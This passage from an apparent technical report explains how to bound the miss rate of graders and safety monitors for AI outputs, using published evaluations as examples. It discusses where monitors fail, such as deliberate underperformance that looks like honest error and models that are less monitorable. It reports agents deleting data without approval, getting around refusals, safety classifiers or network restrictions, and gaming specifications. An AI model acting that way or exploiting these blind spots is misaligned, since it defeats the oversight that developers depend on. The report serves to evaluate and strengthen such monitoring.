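The miss rate is the share of failures that the grader misses, so benign outputs do not enter the formula. Suppose a developer labels a million outputs and finds 10 failures, and the grader caught all 10. The 999,990 benign outputs give a very precise estimate of the false positive rate, but the upper bound on the miss rate is 26%, the same as if the developer had labelled only those 10 failures.

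Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) count this way in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, where they bound how often an LLM judge misses attacks such as prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads). Their largest certification set has 1,800 examples, but n is 903 because the other 897 are benign. Their smallest has 278, of which 140 count. If a judge chosen in advance had caught every attack, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would have been 0.33% with the largest set and 2.1% with the smallest. The judges did miss some attacks, and the researchers set their tolerances at 10% to 30%.

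### The cost of collecting failures naturally

If one output in 100,000 is a failure, people have to label about 30 million outputs to find 299 failures. At 30 seconds each, that is 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person. A bound of 0.1% needs ten times as many outputs, and a bound of 5% still needs 5.9 million.

The grader cannot be used to shorten the search in the obvious way. If people label only the outputs it flagged, every failure they find is one that it caught, and the measured miss rate is zero. Complaints from users have the opposite problem. When the grader blocks everything it flags, users see only the failures that it passed, so a set built from their complaints would have a measured miss rate of 100%. (A developer can use the grader's scores to guide sampling if some passed outputs are also labelled and the calculation corrects for how they were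 chosen, which a later section covers.)

Most developers will therefore have to write failures, provoke them or take them from public test sets. This makes it feasible to collect 299, but the bound then applies to failures like those, which may not resemble the ones in deployment.

### Separate classes of severity

Each severity class needs its own sample size because a pooled miss rate can hide misses on severe failures. Suppose a grader catches all 299 known failures in a set, 3 of which are severe. The upper bound on its overall miss rate is 1%, but the bound for severe failures alone is 63%.

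Collecting naturally occurring severe failures is even less practical. If one output in 100,000 is a failure and 1% of failures are severe, then one output in 10 million is a severe failure, and finding 299 of them would require labelling about 3 billion outputs.

With five classes and a limit of 1% for each, the developer needs 5 × 299, or 1,495 known failures. But with five separate bounds, the chance that at least one is wrong could approach 25%. The Bonferroni correction splits the 5% error evenly, as in the previous section's example, so each bound gets a 1% chance of error and the requirement rises to 459 known failures per class. *Available Guardrails* points out that the requirement per class grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes, so with 50 classes it would be 688. Most of the total comes from needing a separate set of known failures for every class.

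### When known failures resemble each other

A developer with few known failures may ask a model to paraphrase them to get more test cases. A grader that recognises one version of a failure will probably recognise the others, so 300 paraphrases of ten failures give much less information about the miss rate than 300 separate failures.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every observation were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers and credits the formula to Kish (1965):

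Design effect = 1 + (c − 1)·ρ

Effective number = n/design effect

Here c is the number of items in each cluster, such as the paraphrases of one failure. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. It is 0 if results for paraphrases of the same failure are no more alike than results for unrelated failures, and 1 if the grader gives every paraphrase of a failure the same result. With 10 failures, 30 paraphrases of each, and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 300 paraphrases are worth about 19 independent failures.

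Published values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found a ρ of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models on questions about industrial maintenance, with about 45 variants built from each underlying rule. ρ averaged 0.896, so roughly 5,000 questions gave as much information as about 130 independent ones. Both studies measured models answering questions, and a grader's ρ across paraphrases could be higher or lower. Developers should calculate the grader's ρ from failures alone. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that pooling items with different true states makes an accurate model's results look highly correlated merely because the model treats the two groups differently.

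Kaur advises against putting the effective number into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the formula requires a whole number of independent trials and the design effect only describes variance. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own miss rate and those rates vary around the average. The table applies that model to a grader that misses none of 300 paraphrases of ten failures.

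| ρ | Design effect | Effective number | 95% upper bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 77 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 19 | 7.4% |
| 0.9 | 27.1 | 11 | 20% |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 26% |

At ρ = 0.5, putting 19 into the Clopper–Pearson formula would have given about 14%, nearly twice the beta-binomial figure.

A developer whose grader missed nothing cannot estimate ρ, because the results do not vary. The safest choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count clusters. *TRUST* (2026), a study of AI in breast cancer screening, similarly combines images from the same examination, which share a patient and a machine, into one score and calculates the bound per case. For a grader, the developer could pick one paraphrase of each failure at random, or count a failure as missed if the grader misses any version of it. Either way, n is 10. The paraphrases are still useful for finding wording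 that the grader handles badly.

A test report may count the prompts that led to failures without counting the failing responses. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of bad prompts at between 0.33% and 3.09%, but they cannot calculate the share of bad responses, which is closer to what users would experience.

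### Reusing failures and deciding when to stop

The formula also assumes that the known failures did not influence the grader. If a developer rewrites the grader's prompt until it catches all 299, the procedure guarantees a result of zero misses, and the grader may recognise only those 299.

Choosing among graders has the same effect, but milder. A grader with a 5% miss rate has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 known failures. If a developer tries 20 such graders and their misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one catches them all. *SafeRestore* (2026), which certifies image-restoration software, describes a similar problem. If each of five policies has up to a 10% chance of passing wrongly, and the user may then pick any that passed, the chance of picking one that passed wrongly is only guaranteed to be at most 50%.

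The simplest remedy is to tune the grader on one set of failures and test the final version once on another. Jawad and colleagues split their examples into a training set (20%), a certification set (60%) and a final test set (20%). For their first method, they generated 20 prompts from the training set and applied the Bonferroni correction to the certification results. On a certification set with 149 attacks, a single prompt chosen in advance could miss up to 9 and still meet a 10% limit on the miss rate at 90% confidence. With the correction for 20 candidates, a prompt could miss only 5. Using this method, they found no acceptable prompt in 4 of their 12 prompt-injection settings.

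The second method also keeps rewriting prompts in response to certification results, but it limits how much information about those results reaches the search. It first calculates a bound from the training set. If that bound is higher than the one from the certification set, the method reports only that the training-set bound was cautious enough. Otherwise it reports a rounded version of the certification result, which uses up part of a fixed budget. The search must stop when the budget runs out. This method found an acceptable prompt in all 12 settings.

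Jawad and colleagues also repeated the second method on 50 random splits of one dataset at each of two miss-rate limits. It certified a prompt 99 times out of 100, and the miss rate on the final test set was within the limit every time. The guarantee allowed about ten violations, so the bounds were cautious. However, all the splits came from the same pool of attacks, so the experiment did not test the guarantee on new kinds of attack.

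When developers fix the misses they find during validation, as they should, the validation set becomes tuning data, and the improved grader needs a fresh set of known failures. Developers who update a grader every month may therefore use up known failures faster than they can collect them.

The bound can also fail if the developer decides when to stop testing based on the results. Suppose the true miss rate is exactly 5%, and a developer tests the grader on 59 known failures, allowing no misses. If the grader misses any, the developer adds failures until there are 93 and allows one miss, then goes on to 124, 153 and 181, allowing one more miss each time. Used alone, each test would pass a grader this bad at most 5% of the time. But the chance of passing at least one of the five is nearly 12%, and it keeps growing with every further attempt.

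A developer can avoid this by fixing n in advance, or by planning the extra attempt and splitting the allowed error between the two. With 2.5% for each attempt, the grader passes if it catches all 72 failures in the first, or if it misses at most one of the 110 failures in total after the developer adds 38 more. It is also safe to keep labelling outputs until 299 failures are found, provided nobody looks at the grader's verdicts on them before then, because the bound is affected only when the decision to stop depends on the grader's performance.

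### Errors in the reference labels

The analysis so far assumes that every known failure is real. Suppose instead that reviewers label a million outputs, 10 of which are failures, and wrongly label 0.1% of the benign outputs as failures. Their set of known failures would then contain about 1,000 benign outputs along with the 10 real failures.

When failures are rare, even a small rate of labeling errors can make a good grader look useless. If a million outputs contain 10 real failures and reviewers label 99.9% of outputs correctly, they would mislabel about 1,000 benign outputs as failures. A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 9 of the real failures and about 1 of the mislabeled outputs, so its measured sensitivity would be 10 out of 1,010, or about 1%. Nearly all of its apparent misses would be benign outputs that it had correctly passed.

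To keep false failures below 1% of the set at this failure rate, reviewers could mislabel no more than about one benign output in 10 million. When the limit is strict, even a few false failures can increase the number of known failures needed. If one of 299 known failures is benign and the grader correctly passes it, the developer has to count a miss and needs 473 known failures in total.

As with confirmed flags, having a second person check every output labelled as a failure takes little work. If the second reviewer also mislabels 0.1% of benign outputs, independently of the first, about one false failure remains beside the 10 real ones, and measured sensitivity recovers to 82%. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because an ambiguous output can mislead both people. If the second reviewer repeats a tenth of the first one's mistakes, 100 false failures remain and measured sensitivity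 is 8%.

The second reviewer should check every labelled failure without seeing the grader's verdict. Checking only the apparent misses would take less work, but the reviewer's mistakes could then only improve the grader's score. The reviewer might wrongly dismiss real misses, while benign outputs that were mislabelled as failures and flagged by the grader would still count as successes.

### How people overlook rare targets

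Reviewers can also overlook real failures, and experiments on visual search suggest that they do so more often when failures are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. In an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

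Later experiments have repeatedly found the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when 1% to 30% of trials had a target and when 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The size of the shift is uncertain because smaller studies reported larger effects, possibly a sign of publication bias, and over half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

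Training does not seem to prevent people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most 10% of trials had a target, and rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Some of those misses would probably have occurred at any prevalence. Inattention may be one cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, based on a study in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

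Failures are even rarer for people who label AI outputs. If one output in 100,000 is a failure, someone who reads 1,000 outputs a day would come across a failure about once every 100 working days. The experiments used images instead of text, and few tested prevalence below 1%, so it is unclear how large the effect would be for these labelers.

Rarity might even have the opposite effect on labellers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and labellers seldom get that feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, people widened the category when targets were rare and counted borderline items as targets. Labellers who did this would produce more false failures.

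If reviewers overlook 40% of failures at random, the developer has to label 50 million outputs instead of 30 million to find 299, but the estimated miss rate is still sound. If they overlook the same failures as the grader, the estimate is too low. The grader from the first section catches 99% of overt failures and 40% of subtle ones, so its true miss rate is 30.5% if half of all failures are subtle. If reviewers find every overt failure but only a fifth of the subtle ones, its measured miss rate is 11%. A larger n would narrow the confidence interval around 11% without correcting the error.

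The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of trials with feedback and many targets worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting artificial targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

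A developer may find more false alarms an acceptable tradeoff, because a second reviewer can remove most of them. Between stretches of ordinary outputs, reviewers could practise on batches with many known failures, and they could label anything doubtful as a failure. If this tripled their false alarms, the second reviewer would have to check about 3,000 of every million outputs, which is still a small part of the total work.

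## How large are published miss rates, and do they carry over?

In recent evaluations, graders missed between 4% and 74% of the failures in their test sets. The story filter described earlier missed about 0.1%, but it looked for a single kind of failure and rejected about a quarter of all snippets. Before applying a published miss rate to another system, a developer needs to know which failures were in the test set and how closely those failures resemble the ones in deployment.

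### The published figures

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a product that browses the web and runs code for its users. To stop the model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, OpenAI added two graders. A fast topical classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning monitor decides whether that content is safe to show. OpenAI reports a recall (sensitivity) of 0.960 for the classifier and 0.838 for the monitor.

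Three research groups have published figures for general-purpose models acting as graders. Yang and colleagues compared 22 models on AutoMonitor-Bench. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four models to judge whether chatbot answers were consistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, and had two experts label 270 of the responses.

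| Grader | Known failures | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier (OpenAI) | biology content, number not given | 4.0% |
| Reasoning monitor (OpenAI) | hard cases, number not given | 16.2% |
| 22 models (Yang and colleagues) | 1,505 | under 10% to about 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini (Raad and colleagues) | 1,098 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Raad and colleagues) | 1,098 | 18% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Raad and colleagues) | 1,098 | 21% |
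| Fanar, a Qatari model (Raad and colleagues) | 428 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Said and Sani) | about 195 | about 13% |

Raad and colleagues tried three prompts, and the table shows results for the one that gave detailed instructions without examples. Based on 1,098 known failures, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's miss rate is about 8% to 12%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because four chatbots answered each question, so some of the failures resemble each other.

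Graders that missed less usually raised more false alarms. In the human rights test, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 11% of acceptable answers, Grok 7% and Fanar 1%. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.54 between miss rates and false positive rates across their 22 models. Adding examples to the prompt often reduced misses but caused many more false alarms. Even GPT-4o-mini, the best of the human rights judges, would be impractical for measuring a rare failure, because an 11% false positive rate produces about 110,000 false flags per million benign outputs.

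Yang and colleagues mostly chose models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, since monitoring has to be affordable. We can therefore infer little from their results about what the most capable models could do as graders. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had some of the lowest miss rates, while most open models missed a large share of the misbehaviour.

### Why OpenAI's two figures cannot be multiplied

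OpenAI measured the recall of the topical classifier and the reasoning monitor on different test sets and for different targets. The product of the two figures, 0.960 × 0.838, or 80%, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous responses the system catches, even though the monitor reads only what the classifier sends it.

The classifier's recall of 0.960 is the share of all biology content that it recognises in data resembling ordinary traffic. Much of that content is presumably harmless, such as homework questions. The developer needs to know the share of dangerous responses that the classifier sends on. That share could be close to 100% if dangerous responses are full of technical terms, or well below 96% if they are not obviously about biology. The labels were also synthetic, presumably produced by a model. If that model and the classifier tend to overlook the same content,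 the recall of 0.960 is too high.

OpenAI deliberately assembled hard cases to test the monitor and had biology experts label them. Some were harmful responses that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk research. Suppose that half of the failures in the set were earlier misses, and that the new monitor caught 70% of those and 97.6% of the rest, which would give the reported overall sensitivity of 83.8%. Its sensitivity in deployment could then be close to 98% if most failures were of the easier kind, or close to 70% if attackers kept producing failures like the earlier misses.

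The system also has more than one chance to catch misuse, because it scans user messages, calls to external tools and the model's final output on every turn of a conversation. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a weapon would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. The chance of catching that person at some point could be far higher than the chance of catching any one response, though a grader that misses one response may well miss similar ones later. A later section covers the general rule for combining stages.

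OpenAI does not give the number of examples in either test set, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval. At a recall of 0.838, the 95% interval for the miss rate would be about 10% to 25% if the monitor missed 17 of 105 failures, and about 14% to 19% if it missed 162 of 1,000.

OpenAI also does not report the monitor's false positive rate. It reports a precision of 0.647, which works out to about 46 false flags for every 100 failures in the test set. Converting this to a false positive rate would require the number of benign examples.

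OpenAI's table also lists a "system reliability" above 99.9% for both graders, without a definition. This may be the share of time the graders are running. It cannot be the share of failures caught, because the recall figures are much lower, but a reader in a hurry could easily take it to mean a miss rate below 0.1%.

### Cases left out of the count

A published miss rate covers only the cases that the evaluators counted. Fanar's miss rate in the human rights test is 74%, but Raad and colleagues left out the requests that its provider's safety filter refused to process, about a third of the total. The filter blocked 670 of the 1,098 unacceptable answers (61%) and 449 of the 2,258 acceptable ones (20%).

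The result depends on what a developer does when the grader returns no verdict. Fanar flagged 110 of the 1,098 unacceptable answers, so its sensitivity is 10% if the developer releases outputs that have no verdict. If the developer blocks them, its sensitivity rises to 71%, but its false positive rate rises from 1% to 21%. The published sensitivity of 26% does not correspond to either policy. This problem could affect any grader built on a model with its own safety filter, and it would probably be worst for the most severe outputs, which a filter is most likely to refuse.

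Raad and colleagues also left out borderline answers, which affirmed a right but supported a policy that undermined it. When they gave 711 of these to the judges separately, GPT-4o-mini passed 38% and Grok passed 53%. If a developer counted borderline answers as failures, GPT-4o-mini's miss rate would rise from 10% to 21% and Grok's from 21% to 33%.

AutoMonitor-Bench leaves out unclear cases too. Yang and colleagues included a case of specification gaming only if they could find a clear benign response to the same request. This was reasonable, because it is often impossible to tell whether a model has exploited a loophole or made a mistake. But these cases are probably the hardest to grade, so the benchmark may make graders look better than they are.

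Some labels in AutoMonitor-Bench could inflate its miss rates. For part of the safety category, Yang and colleagues took pairs of chatbot replies from an older dataset in which people had marked which reply they preferred, and labelled the less preferred reply as misbehaviour. Since the worse of two replies is not necessarily harmful, some apparent misses may be correct verdicts.

The human rights labels are open to dispute for a different reason, which is that some depend on a reading of the law. The same two people wrote all the questions and labelled the answers. They marked an answer as unacceptable if it supported detaining someone who had made credible public death threats but had not acted on them, because they read the Declaration as forbidding detention for predicted conduct. A judge that passes such an answer may be applying a different reading of the law rather than overlooking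 something. When the annotators checked 270 of each other's labels, they agreed on 82%.

### Dividing by the wrong total

Said and Sani report that their judge had a false negative rate of 9.6% and conclude that it misses one violation in ten. Their other figures imply a rate of about 13%. The judge disagreed with the human labels on 36 of 270 responses. In 26 of these, it passed a response that the experts considered harmful, so the other 10 must be false flags. With 10 false flags, the reported precision of 94.4% implies about 169 correct flags, so the judge missed 26 of about 195 harmful responses.

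| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 169 | 10 | 179 |
| Passed | 26 | 65 | 91 |
| Total | 195 | 75 | 270 |

The stated 9.6% is 26/270, the share of all responses that were misses. The miss rate is 26/195, or 13.3%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 19%. The stated false positive rate of 3.7% has the same problem. It is 10/270, while the correct figure is 10/75, or 13.3%. (Because the precision is rounded, the number of correct flags could be anywhere from 167 to 170, but both rates stay between 13% and 14%.)

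The error makes little difference to the study's main result. The judge flagged 64.8% of all 1,440 responses, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a true rate of about 70% with either pair of error rates. Said and Sani are right that their figure for harmful responses is probably too low.

When failures are rare, mistakenly dividing the number of missed failures by all outputs, instead of by known failures, could hide almost any miss rate, much as negative predictive value does. If one output in 1,000 is a failure and the grader misses half of the failures, this mistake gives a "false negative rate" of 0.05% instead of 50%. Readers can check whether the denominator is the number of known failures.

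### Case mix

Medical researchers call the dependence of sensitivity on case mix the spectrum effect. If investigators validate a test on patients with advanced disease, it will usually look more sensitive than it is for people whose disease has only just begun. For a grader whose failures fall into several classes, the overall sensitivity is

s = Σ w·s(class)

where w is the share of failures in a class and s(class) is the grader's sensitivity to that class. If a developer moves the grader to a system with a different mix, the sensitivity for each class may still hold even though the average does not.

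AutoMonitor-Bench has three classes of misbehaviour:

- 586 safety and permission violations, such as harmful advice or insecure code
- 481 cases of sycophancy and bias, where a cue in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer
- 438 cases of specification gaming

Graders missed safety violations least often, especially when they had to quote evidence, but that requirement also made them flag many more benign responses. They often missed sycophancy whether or not they had to quote evidence, and seldom raised false alarms about it. Yang and colleagues suggest that asking for evidence helped little with sycophancy because a cue's influence is spread through the text instead of appearing in one quotable passage. Miss rates for specification gaming were in between and varied widely from model to model.

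Training a grader on one class can make the differences extreme. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on safety violations in code. Its miss rate for that class fell from 59% to 0%, with a false positive rate of only 3%, but it then missed 86% of specification gaming in code. If nine-tenths of a coding model's failures were safety violations and the rest were specification gaming, the trained grader would miss about 9% of them. With the proportions reversed, it would miss 77%. (The 0% has a 95% upper bound of at least 0.5%, because the whole safety category has only 586 misbehaviours.)

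Broader training did not solve the problem. After training on the full set of 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49% before any training. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern. Training on sycophancy in question answering produced low miss rates for almost every class, but the grader then flagged between 64% and 93% of benign responses. Its miss rates were probably low because it had become more likely to flag any response.

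A developer who knows a grader's sensitivity for each class of failure can estimate the mix of failures in deployment from confirmed flags. The grader from earlier sections catches 99% of overt failures and 40% of subtle ones. If reviewers confirm 90 overt and 10 subtle failures among its flags, dividing each count by the sensitivity for that class gives about 91 overt and 25 subtle failures. Subtle failures are therefore about 22% of the total, compared with 10% of confirmed flags, and the grader's overall sensitivity in this deployment is about 86%.

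This method works only if subtle failures are about as hard to recognise in deployment as in the test set. It also does not work for any class of failure that the grader never catches.

### What could play the part of size?

Engineers who inspect aircraft parts for cracks have a more precise way to describe case mix. They work in non-destructive testing, which means examining a part without damaging it, and they report the probability of detection as a curve against crack size. To draw the curve, they prepare specimens with cracks of known sizes and record which ones the inspectors find. A common formula is

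ln[p/(1 − p)] = A + B·ln(a)

where p is the probability of detection, a is the crack size, and A and B are numbers chosen to fit the results. Suppose inspectors find half of all 1 mm cracks and 90% of 2 mm cracks. The curve through those two points predicts that they will find 10% of 0.5 mm cracks and 99% of 4 mm cracks.

Engineers often summarise the curve with the 90/95 size, the smallest crack size at which they have 95% confidence that inspectors will find at least 90% of cracks. By the exact bound from the previous section, inspectors tested on a single size must find 29 cracks out of 29 to meet this standard. Fitting a curve can require fewer cracks of each size, because results for one size also help estimate detection rates for nearby sizes.

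Even after a clean inspection, the engineers assume that a crack of about the 90/95 size may remain in the part. They calculate how quickly it could grow and schedule the next inspection before it would become dangerous.

Evaluators could apply the same 90/95 criterion to the graded series of failures proposed in the first section. Suppose they test 60 failures at each level, and the grader catches 52 at one level and 59 at the next, where the failures are more overt. The lower 95% confidence bounds on its sensitivity are about 77% and 92%. The grader meets the criterion at the second level but not the first, so the developer should expect it to miss failures at the first level and below fairly often.

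It is hard to decide what the levels should measure. Crack size works because larger cracks are easier to find and more dangerous, so the cracks that inspectors miss tend to be the least urgent. The examples in the table suggest that model failures do not follow this pattern.

| | Overt | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | An agent ignores an instruction about formatting | An agent slightly overstates how well it tested its code |
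| Severe | An agent deletes a company's stored data | An agent deliberately does poor work on safety research |

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor that sees only a model's actions should be able to flag many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. It would have much more trouble with deliberate underperformance, which can look the same as an honest mistake or a lack of ability. Severity is therefore a poor guide to how easily a grader will detect a failure, because it may catch some severe failures easily and miss others that are just as harmful.

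Raad and colleagues found that severe failures can also be politely worded. One chatbot argued that a death-row prisoner should be allowed to volunteer for medical experiments, because consent respects the prisoner's autonomy. The annotators marked this answer as unacceptable because consent does not justify such experiments under international law. Most of the unacceptable answers in the study appealed to efficiency, science or risk management, and few openly rejected a right.

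Overtness would be a better scale, but it has to be measured without the grader's own score, since failures with low scores are by definition the ones the grader tends to miss. One measure is the share of experts who recognise the failure on a first reading. This works for any kind of failure but requires several experts for each output. Another is the amount of direct evidence in the output, such as the number of steps in an agent's record that reveal the problem.

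A scale that seems sensible to people may not match how difficult failures are for graders to detect. Yang and colleagues ordered their three classes by how implicit they expected the misbehaviour to be, with specification gaming last as the hardest to detect, but in the tests graders missed sycophancy more often. Before relying on any scale, evaluators should check that sensitivity rises steadily along it for the grader they plan to use.

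Even with a good scale of overtness, severe failures would need their own sensitivity curve. A curve fitted to mild failures could suggest how quickly sensitivity falls as failures become subtler, but using it for severe failures assumes that severity doesn't affect the grader's sensitivity.

### When the model or the language changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to validate a system and the data it later receives. For graders, a common cause is the release of a new model.

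OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. Each model continued every task from the same point, with another model simulating the responses of outside tools. A monitor then judged both models' written reasoning and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. At severity 3 or above, which includes deleting cloud data without approval, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

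The comparison is fair only if the monitor is equally sensitive to both models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Suppose there were no false flags, and the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe misbehaviour but only 37% of Astra's. Each model would then have misbehaved severely just over 90 times, and the apparent improvement would come entirely from the monitor's lower sensitivity to Astra.

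Such a large drop in sensitivity probably isn't the whole explanation, because Astra also did better on tests that depended on its actions. In one, Sol tried to get around a refused request in 5% of runs and Astra never did. But a smaller drop could explain part of the difference. Evaluators would need known failures from both models to find out.

The monitor gave neither model a severity rating of 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. The 95% upper bound on Astra's rate of such actions in these simulated tasks is about 1 in 18,000 if the monitor catches all of them, and about 1 in 9,000 if it catches half. OpenAI has seen this rating only as a false alarm or in synthetic tests of the monitor, so any estimate of the monitor's sensitivity has to be based on synthetic cases.

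Anthropic similarly compares Claude Opus 5 with another of its models, Mythos 5. Monitoring of Opus 5's use inside the company caught attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. It caught such attempts in fewer than 0.01% of completions, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's. If monitoring caught only half of the attempts, the upper limit on the true rate would be 0.02%. Monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, but that is weaker evidence if this behaviour is particularly hard to detect.

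Graders may also treat related models differently. Said and Sani had a second judge, GPT-4o, assess 150 of the responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash had judged. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses as safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini judge rated 26% as safe and GPT-4o rated 18%, which Said and Sani interpret as a bias towards a model from the same family. But if each of the three chatbots contributed 50 responses, the gap is only four responses.

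Raad and colleagues report the reverse, that judges did slightly worse on answers from their own family of models. They measured this with weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for both classes and gives more weight to the larger class. Weighted F1 is a poor guide to changes in sensitivity because it also depends on how many failures each chatbot produced. Fanar scored 0.91 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.72 on Grok's, but Grok gave nearly four times as many unacceptable answers. A judge with Fanar's overall error rates on both chatbots would score about 0.87 on ChatGPT's answers and 0.58 on Grok's, even though its sensitivity was the same for both.

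Language can also change a grader's sensitivity, which can affect a study's conclusions. Said and Sani tested each chatbot with the same requests in English and in Hausa, a West African language. Their judge rated Claude 4.5 Opus's responses as safe for 37.1% of the English requests and 44.6% of the Hausa ones. Said and Sani suggest that Claude becomes more cautious when it is less certain of the language.

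The judge could also be less reliable in Hausa. If it caught 87% of harmful responses in English but only 76% in Hausa, with a false positive rate of 13% in both, Claude would be equally unsafe in the two languages. The published error rates don't show whether the judge is less reliable in Hausa because they combine both languages. A balanced sample of 270 would contain roughly 100 harmful responses in each language, barely enough to detect a difference of that size.

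## How can misses be found among the outputs that passed?

A published miss rate measures a grader's performance on a test set. To find out what the grader misses in deployment, a developer has to check some of the outputs it passed. This is slow when a million of them may contain only a handful of failures. Reviewing only the flagged outputs is quicker, but it can't reveal any misses, so the grader's sensitivity looks perfect.

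### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It occurs when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients with a positive screening result. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

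| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The Begg–Greenes correction takes the cancer rate among biopsied patients with each scan result and applies it to all patients with that result. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, so about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans probably did. One in eight of the biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, so about 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans probably did. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

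For a grader, the calculation is:

- Caught = flagged outputs × share of reviewed flags that are failures
- Missed = passed outputs × share of checked passes that are failures
- Corrected s = caught/(caught + missed)

If nobody checks any passed outputs, the second line has no data and the correction is impossible.

The correction assumes that, among outputs with the same verdict, the chance of being checked does not depend on whether the output is a failure. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 passed outputs because something about them looked odd, and 5 are failures. Scaling up would give an estimate of 5,000 misses in a million passed outputs, even though a random 1,000 might have contained none. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes a weaker assumption, under which the choice of outputs to check can also depend on other recorded information.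 For example, a developer whose reviewers check more outputs about chemistry could apply the correction separately to each topic.

Even when the assumption holds, a few misses can decide the result. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, rising to 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test with a corrected sensitivity of 100%, in which 122 of the 435 women had the definitive examination. A single missed case would have lowered the estimate to 70%. In their simulations of 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the definitive test, estimates of overall accuracy were about as imprecise as in a study of 100 patients who all had the test.

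In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer checked automatic detectors of agent behaviour on records chosen partly because the detectors had flagged them. According to the paper, the resulting agreement rates describe only the reviewed records. Two people also labelled 40 randomly chosen records and 60 fault events without seeing any detector's output. In this blind check, one detector had a sensitivity of only 50% to 71%.

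### Random checks of passed outputs

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. They can estimate what the search missed by reading a random sample of the documents it left out. The share of left-out documents that are relevant is called elusion, and estimating it from a sample is called an elusion test.

Elusion is the number of misses divided by all passed documents, whereas the miss rate divides the misses by all relevant documents. Elusion equals one minus the negative predictive value and can be tiny even when a search misses most of what it should find. *MCPHunt* (2026) studies whether AI agents carry sensitive data from one tool to another. An LLM judge flagged 12 of 150 records (8%) sampled from 698 that a detector had passed, and the paper cautions that this is not a false negative rate. If the judge was right, the detector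 passed about 56 records that it should have flagged. Calculating the detector's miss rate would also require the number of records it flagged correctly.

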